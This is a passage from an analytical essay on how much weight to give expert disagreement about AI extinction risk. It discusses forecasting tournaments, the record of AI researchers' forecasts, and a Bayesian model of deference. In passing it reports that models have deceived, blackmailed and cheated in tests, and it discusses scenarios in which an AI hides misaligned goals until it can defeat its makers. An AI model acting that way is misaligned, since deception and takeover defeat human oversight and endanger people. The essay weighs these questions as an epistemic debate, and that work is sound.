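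But unfamiliarity might result from scepticism rather than cause it, since people who think an idea is silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary. People who already worry about AI are also the most likely to go into safety research. Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. His survey weakens the claim that AI researchers have considered the risk argument and rejected it, but it doesn't show that they would accept the argument if they studied it.

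### Specialists against superforecasters

If AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, perhaps skilled forecasters should get more weight. FRI tested this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts on various risks and 80 superforecasters spent up to four months making forecasts, explaining their reasoning and trying to persuade one another. The superforecasters had been unusually accurate on shorter-range questions in earlier tournaments.

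AI specialists and superforecasters stayed far apart on AI risk. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which draws on an interview with FRI's Ezra Karger, the specialists gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 0.38 percent. Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90 percent likely by then. If only powerful AI could cause extinction, the chance of extinction given such AI is about 3.3 percent for the specialists and 0.4 percent for the superforecasters. The eightfold gap therefore comes almost entirely from disagreement about what would happen after someone built powerful AI.

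Karger found that the sceptics expected gradual change and thought society was fairly resilient, while the concerned forecasters expected more abrupt shifts. The two groups also disagreed about whether people could coordinate and regulate AI. Machine-learning researchers have no obvious advantage on these questions, which concern history and politics as much as neural networks. Even the sceptics gave a catastrophic outcome from AI a 30 percent chance over a thousand years, so part of the disagreement was about timing.

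Rose Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post co-written with FRI, gives several reasons for caution. Only nine AI specialists estimated the date of advanced AI, and only five answered another question about AGI. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 3 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, but a 3.8 percent chance that it would do so by 2070. Both estimates can't be right, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The AI specialists made a bigger mistake, giving 5 percent by 2100 and 15 percent by 2070. If people can't keep such estimates consistent, the difference between 0.38 and 3 percent may not mean much.

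Hadshar also notes that there is little evidence about how well superforecasters predict technology or the distant future. Their reputation comes mostly from answering short-term questions about politics and economics.

FRI's current panel is better suited to forecasting AI, but its members also disagree. In 2025, a quarter of its experts thought AI had at least about an 81 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 percent or less. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the panel gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario of rapid progress by about 2030, in which AI would compress years of research into days or weeks.

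### How have their forecasts turned out?

Some forecasts about what AI can do can now be checked, and the best-known ones underestimated the pace of progress. Gizmodo reports that in 2022 experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, while superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a newer example, involving a set of difficult programming problems called LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). The median expert on its panel expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one recent set of problems, more than four years early.

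Superforecasters were less accurate than experts about the olympiad, but forecasters did better than experts on MMLU, a test of academic and general knowledge. Forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44 to 57.1 percent, and it reached 67.5. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress by even more. These results show that both groups have tended to underestimate progress, but not that either is reliably more accurate.

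Alexander's grading of the AI Impacts surveys covers a longer period. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a good high-school history essay. By Alexander's count in 2023, six of these forecasts had been too early and six too late, which is about the balance good forecasters would achieve.

The 2022 survey covered the same milestones, including several that AI had already reached. By Alexander's count, nine happened earlier than the researchers predicted and none happened later. The researchers predicted that in 2027 AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, but Alexander's judges ruled that a program called Pluribus had reached that level in 2019. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT achieved five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The predicted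 order of the milestones was also almost unrelated to the actual order.

Alexander thinks researchers were mostly expressing how hard a task sounded. In both surveys, they estimated that tasks that sounded "difficult but possible" were about six years away. That estimate happened to be roughly right in 2016 but was much too long in 2022.

The count of nine early and none late is slightly unfair to the researchers. None of the 2022 forecasts named a year before 2024, so when Alexander graded them in 2023, milestones could have come early but not late. The intervals the researchers gave are a fairer test. Researchers had given eight of the 32 milestones less than a 10 percent chance of arriving as early as they did, while good forecasters should expect about three such surprises. Researchers also sometimes expected progress too soon. In 2016 they were 90 percent sure that AI would beat the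 best human players of Angry Birds by 2023, and it did not.

The record supports Karnofsky's comparison with oil companies. People who build AI systems know a great deal about how to train them, but they have not been very good at predicting when new abilities will arrive, even a few months ahead. That is a reason to give less weight to the dates they forecast, whether the researchers are worried or reassuring, since both groups build similar systems and face the same difficulty.

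Researchers have underestimated AI progress, but this doesn't show that they also underestimate the danger. The resolved forecasts are about abilities, not about whether a highly capable system would turn against people. Faster progress leaves less time for repair, which makes premise 4 somewhat more plausible, but an AI could arrive ten years earlier than forecast and still have the motives its developers intended.

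A sensible reader would therefore defer to different people on different parts of the argument. They would rely heavily on machine-learning researchers for how training shapes current models, which bears on premises 1 and 2. Evaluators such as METR know more than most academics about the unexpected things recent agents do. Forecasters may be useful on the speed of progress, especially if they have learned from their recent errors, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting what happens when an AI can defeat its makers.

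### An immature field or an unanswerable question?

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the disagreement as a warning. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for deep learning, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are alarmed and LeCun is dismissive. They say that almost all the Manhattan Project's scientists, by contrast, would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe. Usually, they argue, a field this divided is too immature to build anything dangerous. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were far from being able to build an atomic bomb. But AI companies can train powerful systems without understanding how they work inside, so the field's immaturity doesn't prevent them from building something dangerous.

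The nuclear comparison is not quite fair, because those scientists would have been agreeing about what a bomb does when someone chooses to use it. A closer parallel is Edward Teller's worry in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had never seen such an explosion either, but their theory was good enough for them to calculate that ignition was extremely unlikely. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what goals a far more capable system would have. On this point, Yudkowsky and Soares seem right that the field is immature.

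An immature field would be divided about advanced AI regardless of whether it was going to be safe or deadly, so the division hardly favours either outcome. It counts mainly against the claim that researchers already know AI will be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the division does not prove their thesis. It also makes MIRI's figure of above 90 percent harder to justify, because that figure requires more knowledge of future systems than most of the field claims to have.

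Lewis's view of modesty leads to low confidence in any answer. If people who are about equally well placed say 1, 10 and 25 percent, a reader has no good reason to be sure of any of those figures or her own. Hanania, whose post Barnett's company Mechanize sponsored, likewise reads the latest survey as showing that the field can't agree on anything. In September 2026, Hinton also expressed uncertainty. He called a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

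Low confidence is different from a low probability. Someone who says that nobody can know, but acts as if the chance were zero, has chosen a figure that most surveyed researchers reject. But a modest reader can't calculate a precise figure either, because the result depends on how the estimates are averaged. The ordinary average of 1, 10 and 25 percent is 12 percent, while averaging the odds geometrically, which some forecasters prefer, gives about 7 percent.

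Yudkowsky and Soares would tell someone who averages expert opinions to judge the arguments instead. That is harder in an immature field, because the person has no settled theory to check their judgement against and may be as wrong as the experts. They can still check individual steps, such as those in the counting argument or Chollet's use of the no free lunch theorem, without a strong forecasting record.

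## Does extrapolating dissent deserve a smaller deference penalty?

A reader who finds every step of an argument convincing still has to decide how much it matters that experts reject the conclusion. The reader can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, and the calculation is simplest with odds. A probability of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9, because the claim would be true once for every nine times it was false.

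### A model with two numbers

The reader has two pieces of evidence, the argument and the experts' rejection, and each changes her odds by some factor:

posterior odds = prior odds × r / k

The prior and posterior odds are her odds before and after she considers the two pieces of evidence. The number r is how many times more likely she is to meet such a convincing argument if the claim is true than if it is false. The deference penalty, k, is how many times more likely experts are to reject the claim if it is false than if it is true. Suppose they would reject it 80 percent of the time if it were false and 40 percent if it were true. Then k is 2, and their rejection halves the odds. If the figures were 99.5 percent and 0.5 percent, k would be about 200.

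The table works through three cases with invented numbers, each starting from odds of 1 to 9.

| Case | r | k | Posterior odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying a measurement | 20 | 200 | 1 to 90 | about 1% |
| Extrapolating, with an argument whose steps people can test | 20 | 2 | 10 to 9 | about 53% |
| Extrapolating, with an argument nobody can yet test | 3 | 2 | 1 to 6 | about 14% |

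A claim that denies a measurement ends up with a 1 percent probability even with a good argument, because experts would hardly ever reject it if it were true. The engineers who thought space travel possible were closer to the 53 percent case, because astronomers' doubts were weak evidence about engines, which the engineers could test on the ground.

Arguments that nobody can test get a lower r because nothing exposes the bad ones. Suppose that 60 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones have a convincing argument behind them. Then r is 60/20, or 3. If experiments exposed 85 percent of the bad arguments, only 3 percent of false claims would still have a convincing one, and r would rise to 60/3, or 20.

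So extrapolating earns a smaller penalty in this model, but it may also make the argument much weaker. With r at 3, the reader would reach only 25 percent even if she ignored the experts, so their rejection is not the main thing keeping her probability down.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. Goodman showed that infinitely many claims are consistent with all existing data, so consistency alone doesn't justify prior odds of 1 to 9. With prior odds of 1 to 999, the 53 percent case falls to about 1 percent, no higher than for a claim that denies a measurement. The reader also shouldn't take her prior from a survey of AI researchers. The median answer in the latest survey is also 10 percent, but starting there and then dividing by k would count the same researchers twice.

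The formula assumes that, among false claims, experts are no more or less likely to reject the ones with convincing arguments, and likewise among true claims. This assumption fails when the experts already know the argument. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) gives an example from economics. Students learn early that a minimum wage should reduce employment, because firms will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than the legal minimum. Economists all know this argument, which can seem decisive, yet a poll of 38 of them found them fairly evenly divided about the effect on low-skilled employment. A student who multiplies her odds by 20 for this argument gives it much more weight than the economists did after considering it.

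Independence is much more plausible for the many AI researchers who have never heard of instrumental convergence than for critics such as Barnett and colleagues, who know the risk argument well.

It also matters how many experts k covers. If each expert's rejection separately halved the odds, ten rejections would divide the odds by 1,024, and the 53 percent case would fall to about 0.2 percent. That would be right if the experts made their errors independently. But where nobody has data, experts with the same training tend to guess alike, so ten rejections may provide little more evidence than one. The case for a small penalty depends on this similarity as much as on the weakness of each expert's guess.

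### Where the experts' data run out

An expert's rejection of a claim is evidence against it only to the extent that the expert would have judged differently if the claim were true. Experts would have judged cold fusion differently if it were real, because the laboratories that looked for extra heat would have found it. But machine-learning researchers could have got all their present results whether or not a far more capable AI would turn against its developers, so their rejection of that forecast reflects their judgement about how to extrapolate. That judgement is some evidence, since they know how training works, but it is much weaker evidence than a measurement.

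Lewis discusses a case that challenges his own advice to defer. He thinks that if someone in the early 1940s had asked whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful were on the way, explosives experts would generally have said no, while the Manhattan Project's physicists would have said yes. The explosives experts would have been wrong because their knowledge concerned chemical explosives and the new bomb was nuclear, not because they had mismeasured anything.

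Lewis suggests choosing between such groups by finding out whether they had talked to each other and, if so, which side had changed its mind. If they had not talked, a third party with access to both might have decided between them, as the American and German governments did when they acted on the physicists' view. The median AI researcher's estimate of the danger doubled between the last two surveys, which is some movement towards the worried side but doesn't show that the arguments changed anyone's mind.

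Picking the right experts takes some knowledge of the subject. Someone who knew nothing about physics could not have known that the question about bombs was one for physicists. *How modest should you be* argues more generally that a person's own reading of the arguments should sometimes affect her credence, even if only through her choice of whom to trust. Lewis partly agrees, suggesting that people might use their own judgement to identify which considerations matter, then defer to others on how much weight each one deserves.

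He also sees how people could abuse this. A Christian might agree with scientists that nobody rises from the dead naturally, but say that the real question is whether Jesus rose supernaturally, so the right experts are philosophers of religion (most of whom are theists). Almost anyone can reframe a question so that the unwelcome experts no longer count. The physicists had a better reason for setting the explosives experts aside, because they had relevant data that those experts lacked. In early 1939, several laboratories found that a uranium nucleus releases more than one neutron on average when it splits, which made a chain reaction possible in principle.

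Nobody has comparable data about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly say that machine-learning researchers have not studied such systems, but the two of them have not either, so the lack of data lowers k without raising r.

### What Lewis recommends when there are no experts

Lewis faced this problem himself when he estimated how much ill health a doctor prevents over a career. He thought he might be the world's leading expert on the question, because hardly anyone else had looked into it, but he still found two ways to be modest. He consulted more distant experts, and was reassured that his low estimate fitted their view that medicine had played only a minor part in improving human health. He also asked whether many people at least as reasonable as himself would agree if they studied the question. He suspected they would be sceptical of his statistical methods, as reasonable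 people often are in other fields, so he lowered his confidence.

A reader can do the same with AI risk. The distant experts might include historians of technology, biologists who study how drives evolve, and engineers who investigate accidents in complex systems. The imagined crowd of reasonable people is partly real, since the superforecasters in FRI's tournament studied the question and gave a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. They may not be good at judging new technology, but if the argument were as compelling as its supporters think, more of them should have found it compelling.

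This is the best answer to people who conclude too readily that, because there are no clear experts, their own view should count for more. They are right up to a point, because their view gains weight relative to everyone else's when k falls, but it doesn't become more reliable. In the model, a reader at 14 percent who decides that AI researchers know nothing about the matter should move only to 25 percent, and many people go much further.

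Poor forecasting by experts doesn't help her much either. AI researchers have often misjudged when new abilities would arrive, but Lewis points out that an outsider with no better record is only level with them on forecasting, and they still know more about the subject. If she discredits one group of experts, she may have to defer to another group instead. For example, someone who persuades us to ignore professional philosophers on consciousness still has to answer the other intelligent people who have thought hard about it.

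Lewis is also unimpressed by people with a reputation for being right when the consensus is wrong. He compares them to venture capitalists, whose bets succeed more often than chance but still mostly fail. Suppose 2 percent of claims against a consensus are true, and a gifted contrarian picks claims of which 20 percent are true. The contrarian does ten times better than chance but is still wrong four times out of five, so their support is a good reason to investigate a claim but not enough reason to believe it.

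### The charge that nothing could count against the claim

Some critics think the risk argument should face more suspicion for going beyond the evidence. Barnett and colleagues say a theory of deep learning is unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none that can be tested on earlier systems. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that has made successful predictions about existing models, not for an actual unfriendly superintelligence. In the critics' view, the pair did not foresee language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and have since maintained that their theory was compatible with whatever happened.

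They call Yudkowsky and Soares's method theological, a word they would not use even for belief in a flat Earth, because that belief at least stems from observations, however badly people interpret them.

This comparison conflates two faults that affect different terms in the model. A flat-Earther denies what people have measured, so k is enormous. If k were a million, even an argument with an r of 20 would leave the claim with a probability of about two in a million. The fault that Barnett and colleagues allege would affect r instead. If a theory would have seemed equally convincing whatever happened, r is 1, and with a k of 2 its probability is about 5 percent. An untestable claim can therefore be far more probable than one that experiments have refuted, although if no result can count against it, none can support it either.

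Whether the charge is fair depends on the version of the theory. Barnett and colleagues also write that the theory most naturally predicts that people would catch today's AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which they rarely if ever do. If so, the theory is falsifiable, and the evidence counts against it. The two complaints are consistent only if supporters began with a version that made predictions and retreated to one that does not. Defenders of cold fusion retreated similarly by adding conditions after failed tests.

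Yudkowsky and Soares would say that they never expected weak systems to plot openly, since a system that plans well would wait. That answer is coherent, but it makes good behaviour nearly useless as evidence, so they can't fairly claim much support from bad behaviour either unless they said in advance how likely it was. The attack on Hugging Face looks like something premise 3 would lead people to expect. A supporter who had put a probability on such an event in 2025 would deserve much more credit than one who recognised the pattern only afterwards.

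A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that many arguments about AI have to be logical rather than empirical, because the behaviour they concern may not appear until systems are very capable. If a person can work out how an AI could deceive its trainers, that is some reason to worry that a future AI will work it out too. The commenter added that critics dismiss experiments that produce such behaviour in today's models as contrived, although the experiments were only meant to show that the behaviour is possible.

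An argument can be sound before anyone can test its conclusion, as the case for the atomic bomb was before July 1945. But by then physicists had measured how often uranium nuclei split and how many neutrons they released, and had run a controlled chain reaction in Chicago, so only the last steps rested on theory alone. Researchers have also tested some steps of the argument for AI risk, such as the claim that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. They have not tested whether a system with the wrong goal would wait to act on it until it could succeed, and much of the argument depends on that.

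### Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts

One way to estimate r for untested arguments is to look at the track record of similar ones. Garfinkel (2022) did this for Yudkowsky's technology forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010. He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it deliberately, and he hoped superintelligence would come first. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably by around 2008 or 2010. The team also announced a new programming language for building it and was very confident in what the language could do. Garfinkel treats the nanotechnology and AI timelines as clear misses.

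He considers Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson more open to dispute. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers with a key insight and little computing power building an AI that would rewrite its own code and soon transform the world. When Hanson pressed him, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. That scenario could still come true, but progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computation and data. Hanson had argued that Yudkowsky underrated both.

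Garfinkel adds that by the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of catastrophe from AI at around 50 percent, based on arguments that still had large gaps. Many of those arguments relied on a very sudden jump in AI capability, which many researchers now consider less likely than they once did.

None of these forecasts contradicted a measurement when Yudkowsky made it. They were extrapolations, and being consistent with the data did not make them come true. Someone who started from his confidence and halved the odds because experts disagreed would still have predicted badly.

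The review is weaker evidence about r than it might seem. Garfinkel chose misses on purpose, and says that a full survey would give a better impression. Two clear misses out of four forecasts would be a much worse record than two out of forty. Garfinkel had not read all the material in full, and gave himself about a 50 percent chance of later wanting to correct something. People who work early on a new subject also collect embarrassing forecasts that more cautious people avoid by making none. A fair count would include the fact that Yudkowsky was taking advanced AI seriously long before most researchers did.

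Garfinkel concludes only that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other intelligent people who have studied AI risk for a long time, and he says the risk itself deserves extremely serious attention. His review is a good reason to discount an estimate above 90 percent that rests on Yudkowsky's authority. It has little bearing on the argument itself, or on people such as Hinton who became concerned in a different way.

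### Amodei on clean-sounding stories

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, makes a similar point in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI published in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the essay as a warning to the world, but Amodei also uses it to criticise people who think catastrophe is inevitable.

Amodei summarises their argument that a model trained to achieve many different goals in many environments will learn to seek power in general, because power helps with nearly all of those goals, and will then seek it in the real world at people's expense. He objects that people mistake this vague argument about incentives for proof. He writes that those who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often clean-sounding stories turn out to be wrong. He thinks it is especially hard to predict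 from first principles how a model will generalise from millions of training environments.

Amodei appeals to experience and doesn't count the stories that failed. The history of machine learning partly supports him, because theory suggested that very large networks would overfit and experiments showed otherwise. But that warning came from specialists, as did the advice about model size that DeepMind later overturned. People who build AI systems have also been too confident in tidy reasoning, so his point favors them over outsiders less than he suggests.

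He objects more specifically that the pessimists tacitly assume an AI will single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal. He thinks Anthropic's research suggests that models are psychologically much more complicated. They absorb many humanlike personas from human writing, and later training mostly selects among these.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Adolescence of Technology* (2026) calls this a caricature. He argues that power is useful for almost any goal, so it makes no difference whether an AI has one goal or a hundred. He adds that an AI that valued good character or followed rules, rather than judging everything by its consequences, could also conclude that it ought to become more powerful. A commenter defended Amodei against the charge of caricature but thought he was wrong to call the assumption hidden, because single-minded behaviour is a conclusion the pessimists have argued for carefully.

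The replies rebut the objection about the number of goals, but they don't settle whether real systems will pursue anything so relentlessly, which Amodei doubts. Mowshowitz expects the psychological complexity to fall away as AI systems become more capable, just as people who master a skill come to act almost optimally within it. That forecast is also untested and based on a plausible story, which is the kind of reasoning Amodei distrusts.

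Amodei considers misalignment a real risk, though he thinks nobody can show from first principles that it is probable. He rejects the view that models will simply do what developers train them to do, because models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. He thinks models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and that some of those will be destructive. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else.

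This position can be right even if no single story is likely. If there were ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10 percent. The four-premise argument works only if every premise holds. But Amodei's version is vaguer, and almost any odd behaviour would seem to fit it, so Barnett and colleagues' complaint about untestable theories applies to his moderate view at least as much as to the extreme one.

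### The forecast that AI will stay safe

People who demand evidence that AI is dangerous sometimes treat the claim that it is safe as if it needed none. Yudkowsky attacks this with a parable in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. A spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money, points out that everyone who invested has received 144 percent of their stake two years later. The spokesperson says that only someone with elaborate theories about the manager's hidden motives and finances could expect the future to be different.

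The spokesperson is relying on a theory too, which is that whatever produced the past returns will keep producing them. An honest fund and a fraud could both have paid out 144 percent so far, so the payments are weak evidence about which one this is. Similarly, a record of good behaviour from AI systems too weak to overpower anyone supports a forecast about stronger systems only with a further assumption connecting the two. Barnett and colleagues' expectation that developers will keep finding and fixing faults in time is such a forecast, even though it starts from observations.

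The parable doesn't show that the assumption is bad. Financial regulators have good independent reasons to distrust a scheme that promises high, steady returns, because they have watched many Ponzi schemes collapse and can inspect a fund's accounts. Nobody has watched an AI behave well until it could win and then turn on its makers, and people disagree about whether the risk argument gives a comparable reason for distrust. Finance experts also recognise Ponzi schemes, whereas AI experts are divided.

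A more useful lesson is that the result depends heavily on the prior. Starting at odds of 1 to 9 treats safety as the default and puts the burden of persuasion on the pessimist. Someone who thought, before hearing any argument, that a new kind of mind more capable than people was as likely to be dangerous as not would start at 1 to 1. The argument with an r of 3 and a k of 2 would then take her to 60 percent instead of 14. Existing measurements don't settle which starting point is right, because both sides are forecasting systems unlike any that people have tested.

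A sceptical default has some merit, because familiar patterns usually continue past the particular point where someone predicts a break, and most specific predictions of disaster are false. But this gives optimists only limited support, because everyone in the debate expects AI capabilities to change a great deal. Optimists have to predict that AI systems will still behave well after that change, or that people will still be able to correct them.

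Untested forecasts deserve suspicion whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 95 percent or at one in a thousand, since either estimate requires knowing a good deal about conditions that nobody has studied.

### What should raise or lower r and k

In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral researcher who studies how to estimate such risks puts the chance of a permanent catastrophe between 0.1 and 95 percent if AI reaches human level. In deciding whether to change his mind, he gives most weight to people with relevant expertise who have clearly considered the case against their own position, particularly when they disagree with their close associates. A colleague of Yudkowsky's who agreed with Yudkowsky, for example, would hardly change his view.

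He has also learned a lot from concessions, because many sceptics accept much of what the worried side says. Amodei, a critic of the pessimists, gives one example in his account of how a model could become coherently destructive. Turner made a concession in the other direction when he called his own result irrelevant after spending years on theorems about power-seeking. Readers can use concessions to see which steps are still in dispute, and the penalty should apply only to those. It would be a mistake to divide the odds of the whole argument by k because experts reject one premise, and then divide by k again when assessing that premise.

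The table gives the features that seem most important in judging a particular claim.

| Feature | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have run tests that would have come out differently if the claim were true | Raises k greatly | The claim that developers cannot train misbehaviour out of current models |
| Experts know the argument and can identify the step that fails | Raises k, and makes it less independent of r | Belrose and Pope on the simplest counting argument |
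| Experts would probably reject the claim even if it were true | Lowers k | Researchers who have never met the argument, or whose income depends on its being wrong |
| Equally qualified experts are divided | Brings k close to 1 | Hinton and LeCun on the danger of superintelligence |
| Researchers have tested the steps of the argument separately | Raises r | The CoinRun experiments, for part of premise 2 |
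| Supporters gave a probability before the result was known | Raises r if they were right, lowers it if they were wrong | Yudkowsky's dates for nanotechnology and AI |
| The argument would have seemed as convincing after the opposite result | Brings r close to 1 | Treating both good and bad behaviour as signs of hidden motives |
| People believe the argument for reasons unrelated to its truth | Lowers r | People who chose safety research because they were already worried |

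Readers can estimate some of these effects. Lewis describes a bet, suggested by the researcher Pablo Stafforini, between a contrarian and someone who doubts him. They hire an expert to read the contrarian's argument. If she moves substantially towards his view, the doubter pays her fee; otherwise, the contrarian does. Suppose a sound argument would persuade such an expert 60 percent of the time and an unsound one 10 percent. A reader who had given the claim a 14 percent chance should raise that to about 50 percent if the argument persuaded her, and lower it to about 7 percent if it did not.
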